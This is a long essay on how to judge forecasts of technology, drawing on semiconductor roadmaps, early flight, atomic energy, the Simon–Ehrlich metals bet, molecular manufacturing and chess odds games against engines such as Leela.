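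Manufacturers instead kept using light with a wavelength of 193 nm. They put water between the lens and the wafer, which raised the NA to about 1.35 and lowered the limit to about 36 nm. To print finer patterns, they split each dense pattern into two sparser ones and printed them separately. Lines with a half-pitch of 22 nm are too close together for one exposure, but every second line forms a pattern with a half-pitch of 44 nm, which the machine can print. A second exposure prints the remaining lines. The ITRS estimated that this would almost double the cost of lithography.

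Anyone who judged the 45 nm target only by the prospects of EUV would have been too pessimistic. The 2001 edition allowed for this by presenting its lists of possible solutions as examples, in the hope that readers would think of others.

Other measurements shrank more slowly. The length of a processor's gate was supposed to fall to 32 nm in 2005, but the 2013 edition dates that size to 2009.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

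For decades, shrinking a transistor made it faster and reduced its power use at the same time. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to:

*P* = *CV*²*f*

Here *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch at a given voltage), *V* is the supply voltage and *f* is the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its former size. Capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7 of their former values, and the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then uses about half as much power, and since twice as many fit in the same area, the chip gets no hotter. If the voltage doesn't fall, each transistor uses as much power as before, and the heat from the same area doubles.

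The voltage became hard to reduce because transistors never switch off completely. To lower the supply voltage without losing speed, engineers also have to lower the threshold, the voltage at which a transistor turns on. At room temperature, a conventional transistor needs at least 60 millivolts of threshold for every tenfold reduction in leakage. In a transistor at that limit, lowering the threshold by 120 millivolts multiplies the leakage by a hundred. This limit is set by the physics of conventional transistors, so the materials and shapes that solved the gate's problems don't remove it.

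People in the industry had long known about this obstacle, but were much less sure whether someone would find a way around it. Robert Dennard and his colleagues set out the rules for shrinking transistors in 1974, and pointed out in the same paper that this kind of leakage would not improve as transistors shrank. The 2001 edition discussed leakage and warned about power, yet still contained a target of 28.8 GHz.

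The roadmap's forecast for growth in clock speed fell in steps. Until 2001, speeds had risen partly because transistors were getting faster and partly because designers had processors do less work in each clock cycle. According to Kahng, the second method was close to its limit by then, so the 2001 edition assumed growth of only 17% a year, in line with transistor speed. The 2007 edition took about 130 watts as the most a processor could use, and reduced the growth rate to 8%. By 2013 the likely rate was 4%.

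Even the 8% forecast depended on an unexplained improvement. The model kept power use constant by having the share of a chip's transistors switching at any moment fall by 5% a year, an assumption Kahng calls "magic, design-based". The 2007 forecast started at 4.7 GHz, so 8% annual growth would have led to about 9.4 GHz in 2016, a third of the target set in 2001.

Designers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip and switching off parts that weren't in use. This kept computers improving, but a program that must run its steps in order gains little from extra cores. Tom Conte, president of the IEEE Computer Society in 2015, said of the transistors produced since 2005 that "they're really not all that much better".

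In 2001, the industry lacked the solutions it needed to keep shrinking features and raising clock speeds. The two efforts may have turned out differently because many separate improvements could help with shrinking, while every attempt at faster clocks ran into the same two limits, leakage and heat. This is easier to see in hindsight, but a forecaster in 2001 could have asked what would have to change to meet each target, and found that a 28.8 GHz processor needed either much less power per step or a way to remove far more heat.

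The failure of 450 mm wafers was different again. A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm one, so it holds more chips and should make each one cheaper. But companies could abandon larger wafers and still cut costs through smaller features and better designs, while makers of leading-edge chips could not give up shrinking features so easily.

### Targets and predictions

The 28.8 GHz figure may not have been a prediction. The 2001 edition describes its dates as "current best estimates", and its foreword says that it predicts the industry's main trends. But the edition also says that treating every number as "on the road to sure implementation" would be a serious mistake. The 2013 edition calls red numbers warnings and describes the roadmap as more a guide to where research should focus than a forecasting exercise.

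The highest-level targets came partly from business needs. Customers expected the cost of each transistor or bit of memory to fall by about 29% a year, and the editors worked out what chips would have to look like for that to continue. They did this to offset the technical groups' tendency to be too cautious. Kahng warns that unthinking extrapolation from past data can lead to absurd projections 15 years ahead.

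A researcher emailed several people in the industry about the 2007 edition, which was much more pessimistic than earlier editions about both clock speed and voltage. The researcher asked whether the earlier editions had failed to foresee the problem or had only set ambitious targets. Most of the replies dealt with the technical reasons for the slowdown. Dennard addressed the question but did not settle it: "I cannot comment on wishful thinking vs hard facts." He added that "betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game", and that Texas Instruments had quit much too early.

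His remark about betting helps explain why a company might pursue a target it doesn't expect to reach. Suppose a firm thinks a red target has a 30% chance of being met on time. Preparing for it costs $1 billion, but if competitors meet it and the firm isn't ready, the firm will lose $10 billion. Not preparing therefore costs $3 billion on average, so the firm should spend the $1 billion even though the target will probably be missed. An outsider who saw only the spending might conclude that the firm expected to meet the target.

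### Forecasts that help to fulfil themselves

Some forecasts can help cause what they predict. If a bank's customers all hear that it will run out of money, they may withdraw their savings and make it happen. The roadmap had a similar but more useful effect. Companies measured themselves against it and tried to reach its targets early to get ahead of their rivals. Government agencies and industry groups used it to decide what research to fund, and academics cited it to justify their work.

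The editors knew about this effect. When they cut the forecast growth in clock speed to 8% in 2007, clock speeds in actual products were already levelling off, and a forecast of no growth would have fit what they saw better. According to Kahng, they rejected that forecast because they thought it would stall innovation that other kinds of chip needed. The 8% figure is poor evidence of what the editors believed, because they chose it partly for its effect on researchers.

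The successes in the table happened when thousands of engineers with large budgets worked on an agreed list of missing solutions, so they don't show how often an industry reaches a goal when nobody knows how to reach it. But the roadmap also directed effort towards faster clocks and lower voltages, and the industry missed those targets.

Chip makers also always had a working product close to the one they wanted, because each generation needed features only about 30% smaller than the last. Many other forecasters lack this advantage. Someone predicting a cure for ageing, for example, has no earlier cure to improve.

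The table also has too few independent targets to give a base rate for red ones. Its three DRAM targets are points on one trend, and a company that has reached 32 nm is much more likely to reach 22 nm. The industry missed its clock speed and voltage targets for closely related reasons. That leaves perhaps four separate questions, all from one industry. A better test would take every cell in several editions and compare how often the industry met its white, yellow and red targets on time. If it met red targets almost as often as yellow ones, then whether a solution was known would have been of little use to a forecaster.

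## Four histories: flight, atomic energy, scarce metals and molecular manufacturing

Nobody had flown an aeroplane in 1900 or run a nuclear reactor in 1930, so forecasters of flight and atomic energy, unlike chip makers, had no earlier version to build on. Many of them published their reasons, though, so we can compare what they knew with what happened.

### Flight

Birds prove that something heavier than air can fly, but not that a machine or anything as heavy as a person can. They were also a misleading model, because a flapping wing provides both lift and thrust, so inventors who copied it had to solve both problems with one device. In papers published in 1809 and 1810, the English baronet George Cayley separated the two problems by describing a machine with fixed wings for lift and a separate source of power for thrust. He knew the steam engines of his day were far too heavy to supply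 that power, and he suggested that an engine burning a flammable gas might be lighter.

By the late 1890s, forecasters had much more evidence. Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides in Germany before a crash killed him in 1896. That same year, an unmanned steam-powered model built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew more than half a mile. It weighed about 30 pounds and was about 14 feet across. Langley then wrote in McClure's Magazine (excerpted in Library of America's *Into the Blue*, 2013) that he had completed "the demonstration of the practicability of mechanical flight". He left its commercial development to others.

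In 1896 the physicist Lord Kelvin told Baden Baden-Powell, who was rebuilding Britain's Aeronautical Society, that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". Quotewise gives this wording, which it takes from Wikiquote. The Engines of Our Ingenuity shortens it to "not a molecule of faith" in flight, which omits the exception for balloons. A blunter line often credited to Kelvin, that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible, usually appears without a source. Kelvin's remark to Baden-Powell contains no argument, so its only weight as evidence comes from his reputation.

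Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers of the time, argued in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901) that doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. Small machines therefore have an advantage, which is why insects fly so easily and the condor struggles after a large meal. He concluded that a machine able to carry a man would need "some new metal or some new force".

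The scaling law is correct, but it doesn't support that conclusion. Lift grows with the square of speed as well as with wing area, so the doubled machine can carry its extra weight by flying about 41% faster. It then needs about 11.3 times the power from an engine eight times as heavy, or 41% more power per pound. By the same reasoning, enlarging Langley's 30-pound model to 750 pounds, the weight of the Wright brothers' first aeroplane with its pilot, would take about 70% more power per pound. That was a demanding target for engine builders, but it didn't require a new force of nature.

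Newcomb knew that speed could provide lift. In *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), he wrote that a plane ten feet square would need a speed of no more than a few hundred feet per second to carry a man. But he couldn't see how anyone would land at such a speed, and he thought that a machine whose engine stopped would fall. Lilienthal, however, had landed for years without an engine. A larger wing also allows a lower speed, and the Wrights' aeroplane flew at roughly 50 feet per second.

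Some of Newcomb's other requirements were just as far off. He wanted a metal so light and rigid that a sheet 20 metres square would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. The Wrights used about an eighth of that area, in cloth stretched over a wooden frame. He also predicted that the first successful flyer would be made by a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect, although Langley's model had flown five years earlier.

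Part of Newcomb's case rested on history. People had wanted to fly for thousands of years, and he thought problems that had long defeated everyone were rarely solved without some means that earlier generations had never imagined. He rejected the reply "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible". That reply relies on past successes with other problems, and he was right that these may not carry over to one that has resisted every attempt. The same way of thinking served him well on rainmaking. Congress had paid for a party to set off dynamite in Texas to make it rain, and Newcomb sided with the scientists who called the attempt absurd.

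Simon Newcomb's best-known sentence about flight is more careful than its reputation suggests. He wrote that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" could make a practicable machine for flying long distances, and that the demonstration of this seemed as complete as any physical demonstration could be. He then allowed that a far stronger material or a way of reversing gravity might change matters. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, written after a long-distance flight in 1911, reported only that he had called the flying machine "a mechanical absurdity". Even with its qualifications, his prediction was wrong, because the Wrights used known substances and known forces.

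The publication dates make Newcomb's chapter look worse. Newcomb says in *Side-lights on Astronomy* that it came mainly from an article in The Independent. Today in Science History dates that article to 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew, and quotes Newcomb as writing there that the twentieth century would "quite likely" see natural forces that enabled people to fly between continents. In the book, published after the Wrights had flown for more than half an hour at a time, "quite likely" became "not impossible".

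The Wrights had made progress by measuring. Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than the published tables predicted, so they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 small wing shapes. They also found that a standard air-pressure figure used to calculate lift, which dated from the eighteenth century, was about 50% too high. They corrected their designs and learned to control a glider over hundreds of flights in 1902 before adding a 12-horsepower petrol engine.

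Even so, the Wright brothers could not predict when they would succeed. Wilbur later recalled telling Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years. The brothers flew two years later, and Wilbur said he had distrusted his own predictions ever since.

Newcomb argued partly from a mechanism and partly from not seeing one. The scaling law was a real mechanism, and anyone could check that it applied only to machines of the same shape at the same speed. He had doubts about landing because no inventor had shown him a method. That was poor evidence, since he doesn't seem to have looked very hard at what glider pilots were already doing.

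### Atomic energy before anyone knew how

Forecasters of atomic energy had an existence proof of a different kind. Radium gives off heat year after year without burning anything, so atoms must contain a great deal of energy. Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had worked out the nature of radioactivity with Ernest Rutherford, was among the first to draw public attention to this energy. *Nuclear Fission*, a history by Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), reports that in 1903 he called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives".

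In *Interpretation of Radium* (1909), Soddy held up a bottle containing a pound of uranium oxide and told his audience that it stored as much energy as about 900 tons of coal. The uranium released that energy over billions of years, too slowly to be useful. Someone would have to find a way to speed it up, and Soddy admitted that "we have no hint of how even to begin the quest". He compared his generation to people who had seen natural fires but had not learned to light one.

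He still thought it could "scarcely be doubted" that scientists would one day break down elements in the laboratory, because scientific methods had been growing steadily more powerful. His prediction therefore combined an existence proof with the solver's record. His energy estimate was about right. He expected uranium to release a little over two million times as much energy as burning the same weight of coal, and splitting it releases two to three million times as much. But he thought scientists would have to learn to speed up natural radioactive decay, which is not how reactors work.

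The novelist H. G. Wells turned Soddy's idea into fiction in *The World Set Free* (1914). He dedicated the book to *Interpretation of Radium* and acknowledged that it owed long passages to the eleventh chapter. In the novel's opening chapter, *The New Source of Energy*, a scientist releases the energy of the atom in 1933 by breaking up a speck of bismuth, but minor difficulties delay any striking practical use until 1953. The first atomic bombs came in 1945, and the first nuclear power station to supply a public grid opened in 1954. Wells's dates were close, but he had no method that could have produced them, and bismuth was the wrong element.

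Other forecasters were just as confident but less specific about timing. In 1922 the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote that people would inevitably control atomic energy, perhaps soon or perhaps in a century. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected it only after travel to the moon. The physicist Francis Aston calculated that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium, as stars do, would release enough energy to send the liner Mauretania across the Atlantic and back at full speed. Nobody has powered a ship this way.

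The same evidence also led both Soddy and Rutherford to speculate in 1903 that a suitable detonator might set off the whole planet, a prediction that has not come true. Radium showed that atoms contain energy, but not whether one disintegrating atom could set off its neighbours, so people who reasoned only from the amount of energy could predict the end of the world as easily as cheap electricity.

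### What Rutherford called moonshine

By 1933 physicists could split atoms on purpose. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, had split lithium nuclei in two by firing protons at them. Newspapers predicted boundless energy and the end of manual labour. On 11 September Rutherford told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who expected to use atomic energy was talking moonshine.

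The fullest version of Rutherford's remark, which Badash and colleagues take from the New York Times, limits it to "the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". Other reports soon left out that limit. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), in Nature, warned those looking for power in atomic transmutations that "such expectations are the merest moonshine". *Splitting the Atom* (1933), in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, reported that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine.

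Rutherford also had a good reason. Each lithium nucleus that split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in 100 million hit its target. If each proton carried one million electron volts, the experimenters put in about six million times as much energy as they got out. Backreaction (2011) compares the idea to making antimatter at CERN for fuel, and calls Rutherford's judgement perfectly reasonable in context. Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators in California, thought the problem was "purely a matter of marksmanship", but he would have needed to improve the aim several million times to break even.

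Rutherford's calculation ruled out one route, but it didn't apply to neutrons, which carry no electric charge and so can enter a nucleus without being repelled. He recognised this himself, saying in a 1936 lecture that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could produce them in quantity without using much energy. A chain reaction produces neutrons in this way.

Another of Rutherford's arguments was much weaker. He had once reassured a friend that if atoms could be made to disintegrate on a large scale, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". In 1939 the physicist Otto Frisch similarly reasoned that a chain reaction must be impossible, because uranium deposits still existed. But in 1972 French scientists discovered that uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, had sustained natural chain reactions about two billion years ago. Rutherford and Frisch had both assumed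 that they would have known about a natural reaction, but these reactions had not blown up the planet or used up the uranium, and nobody had made the measurements that would have revealed them.

### A chain reaction without an element

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, was in London when he read about Rutherford's speech, which annoyed him. He later recalled that the answer came to him as he crossed a street. If some element absorbed one neutron and gave out two, each of those could trigger another reaction, and the number would keep doubling. After about 81 doublings, it would reach 2.5 million billion billion, which is about the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium.

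Szilard applied for a patent on a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, more than four years before anyone knew of an element that would work. On The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein shows that much of the scheme was wrong. In Szilard's main example, carbon and beryllium took turns absorbing and releasing neutrons, but one of the particles passing between them was a bound pair of neutrons, which nobody had observed. Each reaction led to only one more, so the chain wouldn't have grown. Szilard also suggested that beryllium might turn one neutron into two, but that reaction absorbs energy. In an interview on Web of Stories, an acquaintance of Szilard's attributes the choice of beryllium to inaccurate measurements of atomic weights.

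An earlier draft of the patent came closer, describing a chain carried only by ordinary neutrons and naming uranium and thorium as the kind of unstable element it would need. Szilard removed that claim from the final version. Even in the draft, he doesn't seem to have expected uranium to split in two.

Szilard did know what to look for, and an experimenter could test for it by bombarding each of the roughly 90 known elements with neutrons and counting how many came out. He wanted to do this but couldn't interest British physicists. Of the elements he thought promising, beryllium and indium both failed. At the end of 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent, asking to withdraw it.

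That same month, in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Their former colleague Lise Meitner and her nephew Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split and released about 200 million electron volts. They called this fission. Within weeks Szilard cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter. In the spring of 1939, experimenters in Paris and New York found that each fission released two or more neutrons on average. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor in December 1942.

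Suppose a forecaster in 1934 had given a 50% chance that some element could sustain Szilard's chain reaction. By 1938, leading laboratories in Rome, Berlin and Paris had spent years firing neutrons at uranium without reporting an element that could sustain the reaction. If the forecaster thought this search had an 80% chance of finding a suitable element if one existed, they should have lowered their estimate to about 17%. But the laboratories had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it. They expected neutrons to turn uranium into slightly heavier elements, so they mistook the fragments for new elements and didn't look for extra neutrons. Their search was therefore much less likely to find a suitable element than their reputations suggested.

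Experts also grew more doubtful about atomic energy in the years before fission was discovered. In January 1936 Niels Bohr, the leading theorist of the nucleus, said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the practical use of atomic energy seemed. When Frisch explained fission to him three years later, Bohr exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!" The physicist Lev Landau had come closer in 1934. Asked whether nuclear energy was science fiction, he said that it seemed to be with charged particles, but that a reaction started by neutrons that released more neutrons would make it practical.

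Landau's conditional forecast shows the value of a pathway with one missing part. It identified which discovery would matter, and therefore when people should change their minds, although nobody in 1934 could tell from it whether the part existed or when somebody would find it. John Dunning, a Columbia University physicist who had also been hoping for a self-sustaining neutron reaction, wrote in his notebook the day after he detected fission that secondary neutrons were "highly important". Frisch, who had detected fission nearly two weeks before him, didn't think of them until a colleague raised the idea. Wellerstein thinks that it was reasonable to dismiss Szilard's patent before 1939, but that having worked on it left Szilard uniquely ready for the news.

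### Five metals and a thousand dollars

The biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose forecast of mass starvation had failed, argued that a growing population would run short of raw materials. The economist Julian Simon expected the opposite. He argued that when a material becomes scarce, its higher price leads people to find new deposits, use less or invent substitutes, until the material is cheaper than before. His prediction covered the solutions to many small problems at once, and he didn't claim to know who would invent what.

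Simon offered to bet on any raw material, over any period longer than a year. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years. They bought $200 worth of each on paper, $1,000 in all. If the metals cost more in 1990 after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay him. These terms favoured Ehrlich in one respect, because prices can't fall below zero, so Simon could win at most $1,000 in 1980 money but could lose any amount.

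Over the decade the world's population grew by more than 800 million, and all five metals became cheaper after inflation. Tin fell from $8.72 a pound to $3.88, and chromium from $3.90 to $3.70. Consumer prices in the United States rose by about 58% over the same period, so the real price of tin fell by about 72% and that of chromium by about 40%. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

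Human ingenuity explains some of the fall in prices. For example, telephone companies began replacing copper wire with glass fibre, and drinks makers used aluminium cans instead of tin-plated steel. But the price of tin also fell because an international cartel that had been supporting it ran out of money in 1985. A recession in the early 1980s reduced demand for metals generally, and the bet had begun near the end of a decade of high commodity prices.

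Simon would have lost in many other decades. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski ran the same bet over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008, and found that Ehrlich would have won about 61% of the time. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that if the original bet had run until 2011, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals. The 61% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because neighbouring periods share most of their years. The data contain only about 11 separate decades, and 11 tosses of a fair coin produce seven or more heads about 27% of the time.

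The long record is also compatible with much of what Simon believed. Metal prices can rise slowly in most decades and collapse in a few, so someone betting on higher prices would win more often than not, even if metals ended up no more expensive than they began. Simon argued that people would eventually respond to scarcity, but his argument didn't specify when, and ten years may be too short to open new mines or redesign the products that use a metal.

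Simon had a general pathway, in which scarcity raises prices and higher prices lead to more searching, and economists could point to many past cases in which it had worked. He did not specify the particular invention. Leaving that open is safer when thousands of companies can each profit from a small saving than when everything depends on a single discovery. Ehrlich also had a plausible pathway, in which more people would use up a fixed stock of ore, but it led him to the wrong answer in the 1980s.

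### Molecular manufacturing

The engineer K. Eric Drexler described his technology in far more detail than Soddy or Simon. In a 1981 paper he proposed designing new proteins as a first step towards machines that could build things molecule by molecule. His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) called these machines assemblers, and his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) analysed how they might work.

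Chemists usually mix huge numbers of molecules and let them collide at random. Drexler's machines would instead hold a reactive molecule on the end of a tool, move it to a chosen place and press it against the object being built until a bond formed. *Nanosystems* includes designs for gears, bearings and a robot arm of about four million atoms, with estimates of friction, heat and error rates. Drexler calculated that a factory made of such parts could produce its own weight in goods in roughly an hour.

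He needed that speed because atoms are so small. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² of them, so a single tool placing one atom a second would take more than a million billion years to build a gram. At a million operations a second, about 14 trillion tools could do it in an hour. The first machines would therefore have to build most of the others.

Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule buckminsterfullerene, argued in Scientific American in 2001 that such machines could never work. He wrote that controlling a chemical reaction means controlling all the atoms around it, and that there isn't room for enough mechanical fingers to do this because the fingers are made of atoms too. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His second objection, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom might bond to the tool and not come off.

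Drexler replied that he had never proposed separate fingers for every atom. Ribosomes build proteins without them, by bringing the right molecules together in the right position. In letters published in Chemical & Engineering News in 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and make only the materials of living things, so a machine that relied on them couldn't build with steel or silicon. He added that pressing two molecules together in a vacuum would not usually produce the intended reaction. Drexler said his factories would use neither enzymes nor water, and that holding molecules in place would prevent most unwanted reactions.

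Smalley's argument about fingers, like Newcomb's scaling law, was a sound objection to one design, but Drexler was proposing another. Smalley was right, though, that ribosomes are a limited existence proof. They show that molecular machines can build complicated molecules from a supply of suitable parts, but not that machines can build diamond gears. Laboratory evidence was also limited. In 1999 Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho had used the tip of a microscope to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule and bond it to an iron atom. This showed that positioning could control at least one reaction, although they had to work at about −260°C.

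A committee of the US National Academies reviewed molecular manufacturing in 2006 and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such systems might perform, how fast they would work or how many errors they would make. It recommended experiments. This conclusion was reasonable, because nobody had tested the calculations by building the parts.

Researchers have since made progress on pieces of the problem:

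- **Placing single atoms.** IBM scientists had already spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms in 1989. In 2012 a team led from the University of New South Wales made a working transistor from one phosphorus atom placed precisely in silicon.
- **Folding DNA.** Since 2006 chemists have been able to fold long strands of DNA into almost any small shape they choose.
- **Designing proteins.** David Baker won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer, which is the first step that Drexler proposed in 1981.
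- **Building with artificial molecular machines.** In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made one that joins amino acids in a set order. It took about 12 hours to make each bond, while a bacterial ribosome makes 15 to 20 a second.

In 2026, forty years after *Engines of Creation*, nobody has a factory of the kind Drexler designed. That doesn't refute *Nanosystems*, which mainly claims that physics permits such machines. But it matters to anyone who took the designs' detail as a sign that the machines would arrive soon, including writers who make nanotechnology a step in AI catastrophe scenarios.

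The designs described the finished factory in most detail, down to the size of its gears, but were much sketchier about how to build the first one with existing tools. Nobody knew how to make the gears, and all the later steps depended on the missing early ones. Szilard, by contrast, lacked one element, and as soon as someone found it, physicists could begin work with equipment they already had.

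Another explanation, from Drexler's supporters, is that hardly anyone has tried to build such a factory. The large American nanotechnology programme that began in 2000 spent most of its money on new materials, electronics and medicine. If they are right, the absence of a factory is only weak evidence that the designs wouldn't work. But a forecaster estimating whether these factories would exist by 2026 should have considered whether anyone was likely to fund them.

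### Why famous cases mislead

People remember the cases of flight and atomic energy because eminent scientists doubted them and were wrong. A scientist who correctly says that something won't work seldom becomes famous for it. Few people now tell the story of the dynamite in Texas, though Newcomb wrote about it in the same article as the flying machine. He also mentioned the hope that physicists would discover the cause of gravity and learn to control it, but more than a century later nobody can control it.

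The same selection makes the believers look more reliable than they were. In the chapter where Soddy predicted atomic energy, he also suggested that a forgotten race of people may once have mastered it and destroyed themselves, and that the story of the Fall of Man could be a memory of the disaster. Readers who know only the successful prediction will overestimate how reliable his intuition was. In 1933 Arno Brasch of the University of Berlin was optimistic about splitting atoms with lightning, which he and a colleague had tried to capture on a Swiss mountain. If the method had worked, he might be as well known as Szilard.

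This effect can be large. Suppose 1,000 predictions name a dramatic invention but no way of making it, and 50 come true. If historians remember 40% of the successes and 1% of the failures, they will know of 20 successes and about ten failures. A reader of their books would conclude that such predictions come true about two-thirds of the time, when the real rate is 5%. The bias could also run the other way, for instance in a collection of failed predictions compiled to make fun of futurists.

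Case histories can disprove a universal claim. One aeroplane shows that experts can be wrong when they say that a practical flying machine can never be built from known materials. But hand-picked cases can't show how often such experts are wrong. That would require a list of predictions drawn up before anyone knew the results, including the dull ones and the ones that came to nothing.

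## Chess: predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Chess is the strongest case for being confident in a prediction without specifying a pathway. An amateur who plays the best chess program can be almost certain that it will win, yet have no idea how. Chess is also better evidence than famous inventions, because federations and websites record the losses along with the wins.

### Why the result is easier to predict than the moves

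In *Belief in Intelligence* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky imagines the former world champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player trying to guess Kasparov's next move can only pick whatever looks best to them, and they would guess the same move for the grandmaster. But if they believe Kasparov is the better player, they can still predict that he will probably win.

Yudkowsky compares predicting the winner of a chess game to riding to the airport with a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict a single turn, but can predict that the car will reach the airport. The passenger has to believe that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the city, but doesn't need to know where the trip starts.

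Yudkowsky uses the term Vingean uncertainty for being unsure what a more capable agent will do while being confident of the result it will reach. The term is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about a superhumanly intelligent character and was told by his editor that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives the reason, which is that anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play at least as well by making those moves. The principle doesn't apply to games simple enough for people to play perfectly.

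A player's moves can be unpredictable without the player being skilled. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and a spectator who can't tell them apart gives each a 5% chance. If a second machine picks one of the 20 at random, the spectator's forecast of its next move is the same, but they should expect Deep Blue to win and the random machine to lose. A move that looks terrible is probably better than it looks if Deep Blue made it, but probably just terrible if the random machine did.

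Identical forecasts of the moves can go with opposite forecasts of the result. The same is true when two students take a multiple-choice exam in a language you can't read, and one knows the subject while the other guesses. For any question, you would give each of the four answers a 25% chance for both students, yet you would expect the first student to get nearly everything right and the second to get about a quarter right. The first student's answers depend on facts you don't have, just as Deep Blue's moves depend on consequences the spectator can't work out.

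If someone says only that a superintelligence's plans would be beyond our understanding, their description fits both machines. To predict success, they also need evidence of skill.

### Where the confidence comes from

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

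A win counts as 1 and a draw as half. With a rating lead of 400 points, the stronger player's expected score per game is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a lead of 1,000 points it is about 0.997, which is like losing three games in a thousand and winning the rest.

The ratings come entirely from results. Players gain points when they do better than the formula predicts and lose points when they do worse. The formula includes nothing about openings or endgames, so someone who doesn't know how the pieces move can use it. It also works for two players who have never met, as long as both have played enough other people. The ratings are a solver's record with unusually good data, because every game starts from the same position, under the same rules, and ends in a clear result.

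Even in chess, nobody has played enough games between very unequal players to check the most extreme predicted odds. The blog post *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* describes games between its author, rated about 1100, and Stockfish 14, a program with an estimated rating of 3549. The rating formula gives the author about one chance in 1.3 million. The author thinks the true chance is probably much lower, perhaps about the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program.

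### How much material skill can replace

Strong players often make a game fairer by starting without some of their pieces, which chess players call giving odds. Odds games test whether greater skill can make up for fewer resources.

The forum post *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* estimated how well AlphaZero, a program DeepMind revealed in 2017, would play chess without its queen. (ANI is AI that is good at one task, and AGI is AI with general abilities.) The post put AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 points. Losing a queen should therefore reduce AlphaZero's strength to about 1500, so a grandmaster rated 2500 "should reliably crush" it. The Elo formula gives a player with a 1,000-point lead an expected score of 99.7%.

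The games against Stockfish seemed to support this. The 1100-rated author won nine games out of ten when Stockfish was missing its queen, and about half when it was missing two bishops. When it was missing only a rook, the author needed around 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win.

The author tried to avoid blunders and traded pieces whenever possible. In the usual counting system, where a pawn is worth 1 and a queen 9, a full army is worth 39 and an army without its queen is worth 30, so the author started with 30% more material. If both sides trade off all their bishops and knights, the totals fall to 27 and 18, and the advantage grows to 50%.

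But Stockfish wasn't designed for odds games. It chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply well, and when it is a queen down, almost every move loses against good replies. Commenters on the post suggested that a program trained to exploit weaker opponents, or to play with pieces missing, could do much better.

Volunteers on the Leela Chess Zero project, which builds an open-source program based on AlphaZero's ideas, first adjusted a setting called contempt, which makes the program expect weaker replies. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the networks they later trained for particular handicaps were much stronger. The versions that play with a handicap usually avoid even trades and keep the position complicated, so a human has more chances to make mistakes.

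The previous best result for a program giving knight odds to grandmasters at a fairly slow speed was Komodo Dragon's three wins, eight draws and ten losses, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). The later results in the table come from that post, Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela*, Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). A time limit of 3+2 gives each player three minutes, plus two seconds for every move. "Queen for knight" means that Leela starts without its queen and the human without a knight.

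| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time limit | Leela's results | Leela's score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 15+10 | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses | 83% | Leela Chess Zero, 2024 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, grandmaster | 3+2 | 13 wins, 2 draws, 1 loss | 88% | Chessdom |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3+2 | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses | 68% | Kaufman |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3+2 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses | 75% | Leela Chess Zero, 2025 |
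| Rook | Players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90+30 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses | 71% | Leela Chess Zero, 2025 |
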